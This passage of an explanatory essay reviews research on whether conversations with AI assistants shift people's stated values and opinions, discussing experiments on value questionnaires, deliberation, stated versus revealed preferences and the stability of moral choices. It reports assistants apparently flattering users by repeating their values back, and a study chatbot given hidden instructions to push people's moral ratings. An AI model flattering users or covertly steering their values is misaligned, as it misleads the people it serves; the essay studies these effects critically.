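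The deliberative polls had brought opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations did neither. Opinions were slightly more spread out after them than before, though not significantly more so than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. Anthropic has found that its Claude models are especially likely to repeat back values that a user expresses, though it is unclear how much of this is flattery. An AI that repeats Mara's first answer in better words gives her little reason to examine it.

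The six models had similar effects. The researchers tested whether changes in opinion differed between models on each of the 12 topics, and found a significant difference only for emissions targets (p = 0.01). A set of 12 tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time, and this one was not significant after correction for the number of tests. These results are encouraging for the idea that reflection leads people to the same opinions whichever assistant they use, but the tests weren't designed to show equivalence. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two models on one proposal has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations of the change in ratings. Each participant also used only one model, so the experiment can't show whether the same person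 would have reached the same opinion with another.

### The case for choices over statements

A more basic objection is that people are bad at saying what they want, with or without time to think, and that their choices are a better guide. In economics, a stated preference is what someone says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two as instructions for an AI agent, using choices between lotteries.

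Each of 267 Americans chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could see their earlier choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Then they made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from the first 13, and another predicted them from the instructions. Bonus payments depended partly on the agents' decisions, so people had a reason to write clearly.

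The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. Two well-chosen examples of a person's choices worked about as well as the instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing someone's first 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so the useful information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it.

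People had the most trouble when their choices violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair of lotteries is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory her preference shouldn't flip. Many people's preferences do flip, and a short rule that covers both choices is hard to write. For each pattern of this kind in a person's first set of choices, accuracy was about four percentage points lower for the agent that used instructions and under three points lower for the agent that used choices.

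Choices worked better than instructions on average, but instructions worked better for 28% of people. Few seemed to know which group they were in. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than chance.

This is a problem for the reflective view, which relies on people recognising a good account of what they want. But the experiment is weaker evidence about values than about lotteries. Participants wrote their instructions without an assistant to ask what they meant, so the result is stronger evidence against unaided statements than against dialogue. Ellis and Huang also used people's later choices to decide which agent was right. That makes sense for lotteries, where it is hard to see what else could count as the right answer. But if Mara works late every evening,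 an agent trained on her choices would correctly predict that she will work late tomorrow, and might conclude that she values achievement above her family. She might say that she hates working late and is afraid of losing her job. Ellis and Huang note that when people's words and actions differ, for instance because they give in to short-term temptation, their true preferences may be unclear.

The results still depend on which assistant is used, even when it considers both a person's choices and their instructions. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar overall results, but the models differed when the choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Given the same record of Mara's late evenings and the same statement that her family comes first, two assistants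 could reach opposite conclusions about her priorities.

### When two assistants lead to different answers

Suppose Mara reflects on her values with each assistant in turn. With assistant A, she remembers her father's illness and concludes that looking after the people close to her matters most. With assistant B, she remembers turning down a job abroad and concludes that she has neglected her own ambitions for too long. Neither assistant pressures or misleads her, and she endorses the change each time. Both answers pass the reflective view's test, so we can't use the test to choose between them.

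A supporter could reply that Mara should reflect with several assistants and keep only the conclusions on which they converge. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss an ambitious version of this idea, "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes converge. Klingefjord and colleagues prefer to write down what people care about now, because others can inspect the result.

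Convergence is good evidence only if the assistants don't share a bias. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) compared the moral judgments of language models with those of Americans and found that most models give more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Larger models from the same provider were further from the human answers than smaller ones. The study measured the models' own judgments, not their effect on people, but if every assistant raised Mara's score for caring, their agreement would make the wrong score look more certain. Assistants that repeat her first answer would also agree with one another. A better check would be whether she still reached the same conclusion with a thoughtful human partner, or with assistants told to lean in opposite directions.

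Another reply is that Mara could read both answers some weeks after the conversations, without an assistant, and say which she stands by. She may not be able to judge them independently of the conversations that produced them, though. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, most participants didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were slanted, so Mara may not know what to discount. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to reflect with A or B and later showing everyone both answers. Endorsement would be a useful way to decide if most people chose the same kind of answer whichever assistant they had used, but not if most chose the answer from their own assistant, because the assistant would then have influenced the endorsement as well.

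The third possible reply is to give both assistants the same balanced materials, an idea borrowed from deliberative polls. Before Mara rates a portrait about success, for example, either assistant would have to go through the same list of reasons why people do and don't care about success. This should reduce the differences between the assistants, since they would have less freedom to choose topics. Someone still has to write the list, and nobody can do that from a neutral standpoint, as Hewitt and colleagues say of the briefing materials in deliberative polls. But critics can read a list and object to it, which is much harder to do with a language model's habits.

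Some disagreements may remain even then, and they don't necessarily mean that either assistant made a mistake. In the moral graph study, participants agreed that curiosity was wiser than discipline for motivating a child, but they didn't rank curiosity above or below a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between two unranked values like these a "shift in focus" rather than a gain in wisdom. Family and ambition may be related in the same way for Mara. If so, an AI system built around her priorities should record them as tied and ask her what to do when they conflict.

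## Do value profiles shift with the assistant?

Whether talking to an assistant shifts Mara's value profile is a separate question from whether it matters which assistant she talks to. If two assistants each raised her achievement score by half a point, her two profiles would match, but both would differ from the one she would have given on paper.

The most direct evidence on both questions comes from an experiment that Rahman and colleagues published in September 2026. They measured Schwartz's values, rather than opinions or moral judgments, in 200 US adults, most of whom talked to an AI system partway through.

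### Three dilemmas and three short questionnaires

Each participant read three dilemmas from Reddit in which personal interests conflicted with obligations to others. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who pays half his family's rent and cares for a younger sibling has signed a lease on a home two hours away. After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and then rated 19 portraits from the PVQ-RR.

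The study introduced AI only with the second dilemma. Fifty people discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, fifty with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without knowing which model they had. The same instructions described each model as a "thinking partner" and told it not to recommend an action, argue for any value or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same scripted question about what was worth weighing. Participants then typed freely until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The other fifty people, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. This text combined the three models' restatements of points already in the post.

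The assistants had no part in the questionnaire. They couldn't explain a portrait or record an answer wrongly, so they could affect the scores only by influencing the respondent. This rules out the simplest mode effects, but it also makes the experiment indirect evidence about assistants that ask the value questions themselves.

Rahman and colleagues split the 57 portraits into three forms of 19, one per value, so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. A single portrait is a poor measure of a value, so they analysed only the four higher-order groups. Each form has four portraits for openness to change (including hedonism), three for self-enhancement, and five each for conservation and self-transcendence. The portraits for face and humility, which lie on borders between groups, count only towards a person's mean rating.

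To check the forms, the team had 100 other people complete all 57 portraits. Scores from one form correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire, but these correlations are inflated because each form is a third of the full questionnaire. Agreement between single forms was lower, at 0.66 to 0.84. All 24 equivalence tests passed, but they allowed differences of up to 0.5 points, which is larger than any shift on the study's main measure. Average scores differed between forms by up to 0.37 points for openness and self-enhancement.

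The forms are therefore not interchangeable for detecting effects of this size, and the main study relied on counterbalancing instead. The researchers rotated forms and dilemmas through six orders, so each form and each dilemma appeared in every position. All four groups received the same mix, so a form that drew higher self-enhancement ratings would have raised the scores of all four groups alike.

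### The personal-focus axis

Schwartz groups openness to change and self-enhancement as values with a personal focus, and conservation and self-transcendence as values with a social focus. The study's main measure is the difference between the two:

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

OC, SE, CO and ST are the scores for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Each score is weighted by its number of portraits, so the first fraction is the average of seven ratings and the second is the average of ten. A score of zero means a person values both sides equally.

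Rahman and colleagues calculated the axis from centred scores, but raw scores give the same result. Centring subtracts a person's mean rating, m, from each of the four scores. The first fraction therefore falls by (4m + 3m)/7 = m and the second by (5m + 5m)/10 = m, so the difference between them doesn't change. The four separate scores, however, depend on centring, as the table shows for someone who rates all three self-enhancement portraits one step higher and changes nothing else.

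| | Change in raw score | Change in centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0 | −0.16 |
| Self-enhancement | +1 | +0.84 |
| Conservation | 0 | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 0 | −0.16 |
| Personal focus | +0.43 | +0.43 |

So a friendly chat that made people rate every portrait higher couldn't shift their scores on the axis. A change in how widely people spread their ratings couldn't explain the results either. All four groups started on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47, and after the conversations the averages of all three AI groups were on the personal side. Wider ratings would have moved the averages further from zero, and narrower ratings would have moved them towards zero but not past it.

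The effect of each assistant is a difference between two changes:

effect = (group's later score − its first score) − (control's later score − its first score)

Suppose one group's score moves from −0.40 to 0.14 and the control group's from −0.35 to −0.24. The changes are 0.54 and 0.11, so the effect is 0.43. Subtracting the control group's change removes any change caused by reading dilemmas, giving advice and repeatedly answering value questions.

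### The shift and how it faded

Straight after the conversation, all three groups had moved towards personal focus relative to the control group.

| Model | Shift in scale points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.31 | 0.37 |

All three shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the reported figures imply a 95% interval of about ±0.26 points around each. A shift of 0.51 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the starting distribution to about the 69th percentile.

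Self-enhancement changed most, with its centred score rising by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. By the formula, a rise of 0.55 in self-enhancement alone moves the axis by 0.55 × 3/7, or 0.24, so changes in the other groups of values account for the remaining 0.07 to 0.19. The centred score for self-transcendence fell, but mostly because people's mean ratings rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points. Its raw score fell by only 0.01 to 0.20. Concern for others lost relative weight mainly because people rated success and power higher.

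Participants then read the third dilemma without AI, and the differences from the control group shrank to between −0.06 and 0.08, none of them significant. This round took about six minutes, so the shift faded quickly. However, about a third of the fading came from the control group, which moved another 0.11 points towards personal focus. The AI groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points but didn't return all the way to where they had started. Across all four groups of values, their average profiles were still about 60% as far from the starting point as they had been straight after the conversation.

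Subtracting the control group's drift is still the right way to estimate the conversation's effect, since that drift presumably comes from repeating the task. But with 50 people per group, the data are compatible with a remaining effect of 0.2 or even 0.3 points for one of the models. The third dilemma may also have helped the shift fade by bringing new considerations to mind, so the shift might last longer than six minutes if Mara closed the chat and went for a walk instead.

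One difference appeared only in the third round, when the distance between each person's profile and their group's average shrank relative to the control group. The change was clear for GPT-5.4 and Gemini but not significant for Claude. Rahman and colleagues then separated the direction of a profile, which reflects the relative order of its values, from its magnitude, which is how strongly a person distinguishes between values. The spread of magnitudes shrank by 39% of its starting size relative to the control group, while the spread of directions didn't detectably change.

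This narrowing is harder to interpret than the shift. About half of it comes from the control group, whose profiles spread out while the others contracted, and the researchers don't explain why the narrowing would appear after the shift in averages had faded. If it is real, comparing group averages would miss it, but the reduced spread could weaken the scores' correlations with behaviour.

### What the experiment can't separate

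The second round lasted 12 to 14 minutes for people who talked to a model and about nine for the control group, which read a fixed text. People who talked to a model also had to put questions and thoughts into words, which the control group didn't do before writing its advice. A few more minutes of writing alone, or a talk with a friend, might have produced the same shift. Austin and colleagues' experiment on political attitudes left the same doubt.

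The control group also read text written by AI, so the comparison is a strict test of conversation but doesn't measure the effect of the text itself. If the fixed text also moved people towards personal focus, the full effect of using an assistant is larger than 0.43 points.

A more basic gap is that the researchers reported no test, in the main analysis or the appendix, of whether the portraits worked the same way after a conversation as after the fixed text. They tested whether the three forms gave similar scores. A rise of 0.55 in self-enhancement is a total of 1.65 steps over three portraits. All three might have risen by about half a step, as they would if success and power had become more important to people. Or a talk about a career might have changed how people read one portrait about achievement, and most of the rise might have come from that portrait.

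Rahman and colleagues argue that a few items can't explain the result, because opposite groups of values moved in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts. This pattern, which they call a rotation of the value circle, made up at least 99% of the change in each AI group. That is good evidence that more than self-enhancement changed, since by a rough calculation a rise in self-enhancement alone would have made the figure about two-thirds. But these figures are based on the average of each group of values, so they can't reveal one odd portrait inside a group. The study is also too small to test individual items usefully, because the forms were rotated and only about 17 people per model rated any given portrait straight after the conversation.

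The advice participants wrote shows that the exchange affected their thinking. It shared more words with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The difference was five to seven percentage points of the content words, and the advice was also closer in meaning to their own conversation. Yet the participants who borrowed most from the assistant weren't those whose values shifted most, so borrowed language doesn't explain the shift. Ratings of the assistant's quality, likeability and trustworthiness didn't predict the shift either.

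Participants considered other people's dilemmas. Someone deciding about her own job may talk longer and disclose more, which could make the effect larger, but she may also start with clearer priorities, which could make it smaller. The researchers also chose dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones, the same contrast their main measure captures. A conversation about whether to travel or stay somewhere safe might instead shift the balance between openness and conservation. The experiment took one sitting of about half an hour, and all participants came from one country.

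### Whether the choice of model mattered

All three models shifted profiles in the same direction by roughly similar amounts, but the study doesn't establish that they are interchangeable. Rahman and colleagues report that the largest gap between models was 0.145 points, which matches the gap in the third round. Straight after the conversation, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini was 0.117. They estimate that the study had less than an 80% chance of detecting any gap smaller than 0.372, so it could have missed a true difference nearly as large as the whole effect of talking to an assistant.

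An equivalence test makes the problem clearer. From the reported figures, the 90% interval for the gap of 0.117 runs from about −0.10 to 0.34. The models would count as equivalent only with a margin of more than 0.34 points, which would treat a difference as large as most of the shift the study set out to detect as negligible. With a margin of 0.15 and no true difference, the study would need about 340 people per model, instead of 50, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The study's comparison of the direction of change has the same weakness, because the three directions were only about 10 degrees apart on the value circle, but each estimate was uncertain by about 20 degrees either way.

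The comparison was also narrower than the one Mara faces, because the experiment used the same instructions and interface for every model, while the three companies' own products differ in both. The models still differed in style. The typical first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from GPT-5.4 and 87 from Gemini. People who received more words didn't shift more, but the study could have missed a modest relationship.

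Each model gave different people similar replies. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same content, these replies averaged 0.88 to 0.90, while the participants' own messages averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Any slant in a model's replies would therefore affect most of its users in the same way and wouldn't average out in a large sample.

Even if the average shifts were proven equal, one person's profile could still shift differently depending on the model, which is what matters most for an individual's profile. For example, GPT-5.4 might move ambitious people and Gemini cautious ones, with the same average shift. This design could not detect that difference because each participant talked to only one model, as in *DeliberationBench*. Doing so would require the same people to talk to both models.

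### Whether the models' own values explain the direction

Rahman and colleagues suggest that people moved towards personal focus because the models lean that way. They cite audits in which commercial models express priorities typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, where people tend to give more weight to autonomy, achievement and personal interests. Three companies that train models on overlapping text with similar methods could well produce the same lean.

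The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers didn't measure the values of the three model versions or report how much of each conversation dealt with personal interests and obligations. Another difficulty is that all the participants were American. A model with typical American priorities wouldn't obviously move an average group of Americans in any direction. For the explanation to hold, the model would have to lean further towards personal focus than they did.

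Not all audits of language models point towards self-enhancement. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* found that most models' moral judgments gave more weight to care and fairness than Americans' did. Care and fairness are closer to self-transcendence than to self-enhancement, yet self-transcendence fell in relative terms. This doesn't refute the explanation, because moral judgments aren't values, but it shows that the predicted direction depends on which audit is used.

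The task itself could also have caused the shift. Every dilemma was told in the first person by someone whose own plans were at stake. People who discuss such a post for ten minutes may come to sympathise with the poster's wishes, whoever their partner is. All three groups would then move in the same direction even if the models had no lean.

A few additions to the design would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could have the same model versions fill in the PVQ-RR. If the models rated achievement and power lower than the participants did, a simple pull towards the models' values couldn't explain the shift. Researchers could also have some participants discuss the posts with a person instead of a model, or rewrite the posts from the point of view of the sibling or the partner. If the models' lean is responsible, the shift should persist with the rewritten posts and disappear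 when participants talk to a person who doesn't share that lean.

### Chatbots with a direction to push in

Unlike the assistants in this experiment, the chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) was instructed to influence people. Despite its title, the paper measured moral judgments of particular acts rather than values. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. It had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. After rating each of the other four acts, participants chatted about neutral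 subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again two weeks later.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The average for the neutral condition doesn't show this drift because it combines high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues therefore compared acts with similar starting ratings. Right after the chat, both upward and downward shifts were larger for acts that people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot, so the immediate effect seems real. Part of the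 effect may come from thinking about an act for five minutes, which nobody in the neutral condition did.

It is less clear whether the effect lasted. Over the following two weeks, high ratings also fell in the neutral condition but stayed about the same in the persuasive condition, so the gap between the two narrowed. Teng and colleagues take the steady ratings as evidence of lasting persuasion, but they don't report whether the total change from the first rating to the last still differed significantly between the conditions.

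Teng and colleagues' claim that the effect grew stronger has even less support. The ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the chat in any condition. Teng and colleagues also combined both directions into one index of how far people followed the chatbot, and they report effects of 0.18 standard deviations at first and 0.41 later. But the test statistics printed beside these figures imply effects of about 0.49 and 0.31 when measured against the spread of the differences between conditions, so on that calculation the effect shrank.

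If the two-week effect is real, it doesn't contradict the quick fading that Rahman and colleagues found. The Hong Kong participants judged the same acts again and could remember what they had concluded about the manager. The American participants rated new portraits after a new dilemma, so remembering an earlier verdict didn't help them much. A person can keep a changed opinion about nepotism for weeks without changing how important fairness is to her relative to her other values.

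Chatbots can also affect how people describe themselves. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment from *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, 2026), in which people's reports of their own personality moved towards the traits that a chatbot displayed. The result doesn't carry over directly to values, because personality traits describe what someone is like, while values describe what they consider important. But people also describe themselves when they answer the PVQ-RR. If people adopt some of a chatbot's traits, a driven, competitive assistant and a gentle one could cause their users' value profiles to diverge. Rahman and colleagues gave all three models the same role, which would have hidden most of this effect.

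### How easily values move without AI

Psychologists were shifting answers to value questionnaires long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change the importance people give to Schwartz's values. It didn't calculate an average effect because the experiments differed too much, but the individual results give a rough idea of how large the changes were.

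| What participants did | What changed | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| People with both Western and Chinese backgrounds saw pictures of Western culture | Personal-focus values rose | 0.40 |
| The same kind of participants saw pictures of Chinese culture | Social-focus values rose | 0.43 |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Universalism rose | 0.40 |
| Spent 30 minutes reading and writing about helping others | Self-transcendence rose | 0.53 |
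| The same 30-minute task, with a test four weeks later | Self-transcendence was still higher | 0.43 |
| Wrote reasons for or against equality, then argued against an attack on it | Equality was rated more important | 0.57 |

The shifts of 0.37 to 0.51 after a conversation with AI are in the same range. This is surprising at first, because most of these tasks targeted particular values, while Rahman and colleagues' assistants had instructions not to argue for any value. In the 30-minute task, for example, participants read research on the benefits of helping, ticked off helpful things they had done, recalled one such occasion and wrote an essay to persuade others.

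The comparison is rough, however, because the effects come from different questionnaires and designs, and researchers don't all divide by the same standard deviation. The review also covers only peer-reviewed articles, many with small student samples. Small studies reach significance mainly when their estimates happen to be large, so the published effects are probably too high. Rahman and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had a larger sample than most. Their result may therefore be large for this research, or it may shrink in a replication, as the older effects might.

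The experiment with pictures of Western culture suggests how Rahman and colleagues' explanation might work. If ten pictures can raise personal-focus values by 0.40 standard deviations, a conversation full of Western assumptions might do the same without anyone arguing for success or independence. But the effect may depend on having two cultures to switch between, as the participants in the picture experiment did and most Americans presumably don't.

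The review also weakens the objection that values must be more stable than opinions because people have had longer to settle them. The psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed in 1998 that many values are truisms, which are so widely shared that nobody has to defend them, and so people rarely work out why they hold them. When Maio and Olson asked participants to list reasons why self-transcendence values were or weren't important to them, the ratings of those values changed, and according to Russo and colleagues they went up. In another experiment, people who read a message attacking equality rated equality less favourably afterwards and were less sure of their rating. The researchers think attitudes are often harder to attack than values, because people have built up arguments for their attitudes.

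An assistant that asks Mara why loyalty matters to her would be repeating Maio and Olson's procedure. The experiments suggest that this question can change her rating either way, though survey designers might consider it neutral and supporters of reflection might expect it to improve her answer. So a simple precaution is to collect the ratings before the assistant asks for reasons. Rahman and colleagues likewise recommend measuring values before the conversation, away from the assistant, or again after a delay.

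How long such changes last may depend on how they come about. Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin, whose model Russo and colleagues use to organise several of the experiments, distinguish an automatic route from an effortful one. On the automatic route, something in the surroundings brings a value to mind, and the effect fades unless this happens repeatedly. Change can last when people take the effortful route and consciously reconsider what matters to them. The fading after a single AI conversation looks like the automatic route, and the result four weeks after half an hour of reading and writing looks more like the effortful one. A person who consults the same assistant every day could get the repetition needed for an automatic change to last, but Rahman and colleagues' participants had one conversation each, so their results can't show whether the small shifts would accumulate.

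## Is a difference noise, changed values or a changed measure?

If Mara answered the same questionnaire twice through the same assistant, her two profiles would still differ a little. Anyone attributing a difference to a new assistant first needs to know how large this ordinary variation is. A larger difference could mean that her values changed or that the questionnaire no longer measured the same thing.

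### The same choice ten times

Some of the most detailed evidence on day-to-day variation concerns moral judgments rather than values. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their positions and the order of their details shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

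The larger of the two experiments had 52 participants with enough answers to analyse. Three of its repeated pairs were easy, and over 99% of all answers to them favoured the same patient. On these, people departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. On the three pairs that divided participants, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. (The abstract gives 10% to 18% for controversial cases across both experiments, which is a wider range than the tables support.)

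These percentages understate how often a single repeat would give a different answer. Someone who picks patient A 16 times out of 20 departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, but two of her answers chosen at random differ 34% of the time. By a rough calculation, on the pairs that divided participants, about a fifth of repeats would give a different answer. So if researchers asked such questions once through each of two assistants, about a fifth of the answers would change even if the assistants had no effect.

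Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they changed their minds there on less than 2% of the repeated pairs. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Reversals were most common when the two patients scored nearly equal under the participant's own weighting of details such as years of life gained. The top values in a profile are often nearly equal too, so their order may be just as unstable.

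Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who changes her answer may be indifferent between the options. If she is asked which of two patients should get a kidney, she can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without any change in her priorities. A questionnaire that recorded only her latest choice would show a preference she doesn't have.

The team also tested whether people changed how they made decisions. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and used each model to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions gave the same prediction for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The figure was only 89% for a simulated participant who always followed the same rule, because 60 choices aren't enough to identify a rule exactly.

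Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. The gap could also be noise, because the simulated participant never wavered. If someone with fixed priorities sometimes wavered on close calls, their models would also agree less than 89% of the time.

### Drift in the answers that train AI

One way to tell noise from lasting change is to vary the time between two measurements. Noise makes answers differ about as much after a day as after a year, while lasting change accumulates. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment on a larger scale, with five planned sessions about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

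The researchers again fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, as drift would produce, but the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12.

They then split people at the median on how steady their answers to the repeated pairs were, and again on how well their models from successive sessions agreed. Of the 404 people, 147 were in the steadier half on both measures, 153 were in the less steady half on both, and 104 were in the steadier half on only one. This grouping doesn't separate drift from noise cleanly, because a model fitted to noisy answers also varies from session to session. The 153 people in the less steady half on both measures showed large cumulative changes in the weights they gave to patients' details. But noise alone would make this total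 grow, because it adds up the changes from each session to the next and can never fall.

People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer details in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired. Keswani and colleagues say choices alone can't show which explanation is right. A developer would want an AI system to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second.

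Less steady people were harder to predict. When a model was trained on one person's choices, its error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Noise alone could produce these gaps, so they aren't evidence of drift. Models trained on a single session provide better evidence. For the least steady group, these models made more mistakes the further a choice was from the training session. The trend was significant for three of the four training sessions, even though the whole experiment took no more than about two weeks.

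The remedies for noise and changed values conflict. Suppose Mara puts family first in four sessions and her career first in the fifth. If the difference is noise, a developer should average all five sessions, which keeps family first. If her values have changed, the developer should give recent answers more weight, which may put her career first. Using the wrong remedy means either missing a real change in her values or mistaking a passing answer for one.

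### How stable values are over years

Studies of values themselves cover much longer periods. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. The correlation between each person's ranking of nine values at the start and at the end averaged 0.61, with a median of 0.70, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of people. The youngest generation changed most, with an average correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.64 for baby boomers.

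Leijen and colleagues also measured how well people kept their rank order on each value. Averaged over the nine values, the correlation was about 0.54 between waves one year apart, 0.53 between waves two or three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation of 1 therefore happened within a year. This is what a lot of noise and a little lasting change would produce. A simple model assumes that every wave contains the same amount of error and that people's real priorities drift at a steady rate:

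correlation after t years = reliability × (yearly stability)^t

The figures fit a reliability of about 0.55 and a yearly stability of about 0.98. With those values, people's true rank order would still correlate at about 0.8 after twelve years, although their measured scores correlate at only 0.44. This rough calculation suggests that most of the apparent instability was measurement error.

The reliability in this calculation doesn't carry over to the PVQ-RR, because the Dutch panel used an older set of value items. The sample may also have been unusual, since it included only people who took part in every wave. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) raise this second objection in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which analyses 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from the same panel. They too found that values change during adulthood, and more so at younger ages. They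 first confirmed that the items worked the same way in every wave, but only for scales with at least three items, which excluded self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found that values keep developing in adults, but more slowly than earlier in life. In earlier studies they cite, people's scores correlated at 0.75 on average after six weeks and at 0.56 after one to two years. Two long-running German panels also showed gradual change.

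So if many people's profiles look very different in March and June, and the provider replaced the assistant's model in between, lasting change in their values is an unlikely explanation. A short-lived change is still possible, because a shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found, which mostly faded within minutes, would not show up in any of these panels.

The pattern of changes also helps rule out noise. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which compatible values moved in the same direction and conflicting values moved in opposite directions. Random error in separate answers wouldn't produce this pattern, though a slanted conversation could.

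### When one person's profile has changed

To decide whether a single person's score has changed, psychologists calculate how far apart two scores must be before error becomes an unlikely explanation:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

The 2 is there because both scores contain error. With a standard deviation of 0.84 and a reliability of 0.76, the result is about 1.14 points. If nothing had changed, error would produce a difference at least that large 5% of the time.

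These inputs are illustrative. The standard deviation is close to the one that Rahman and colleagues' results imply for their personal-focus scores, and the reliability is plausible for a short scale, but neither comes from people who took the PVQ-RR twice through the same assistant.

Suppose an assistant raises the scores of 50 people by exactly 0.4 points each. Their average change has a standard error of about 0.08, so researchers can be confident that the group has shifted. But 0.4 is far below the threshold of 1.14, so they can't say that any one person's profile has changed. About 10% of the group would pass the threshold anyway, because measurement error added to their increase. Treating these people as the ones the assistant influenced most would be a mistake, since everyone's real change was the same.

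Showing that two values have swapped places takes a larger change, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two values has to change by about 1.6 points. If Mara answered four times with each assistant and the researchers averaged her scores, these thresholds would halve. To detect a change of 0.4 points in her score on one value, they would need about nine sessions with each assistant, and she would have to answer afresh each time rather than recall earlier answers.

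The result also depends on how researchers estimate reliability. Cronbach's alpha is based on the agreement between items in one sitting. If a bad day at work lowers all three of Mara's achievement ratings, the shared drop counts as consistency in alpha but would count as error in a retest a week later. With a retest correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.76, the threshold would rise from 1.14 to 1.47 points.

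Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, point out that researchers ask people the same question twice either to estimate error or to measure real change. With only two answers per person, they have to make an assumption about one to estimate the other. A short interval leaves little time for real change but makes the first answer easier to remember.

### A questionnaire and choices on the same day

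Two measures can disagree even when people have had no time to change. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 55 adults born in the United States completed an older, 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers ten values. They then said what they would do in about 107 everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The researchers kept the 47 people who passed enough attention checks. For each dilemma, language models had written four possible actions, each meant to express a different value. In one dilemma, a mother learns that her three-year-old is about to meet his father's new partner. Two of her options are to insist on being consulted in future and to focus on how much her son will enjoy the day.

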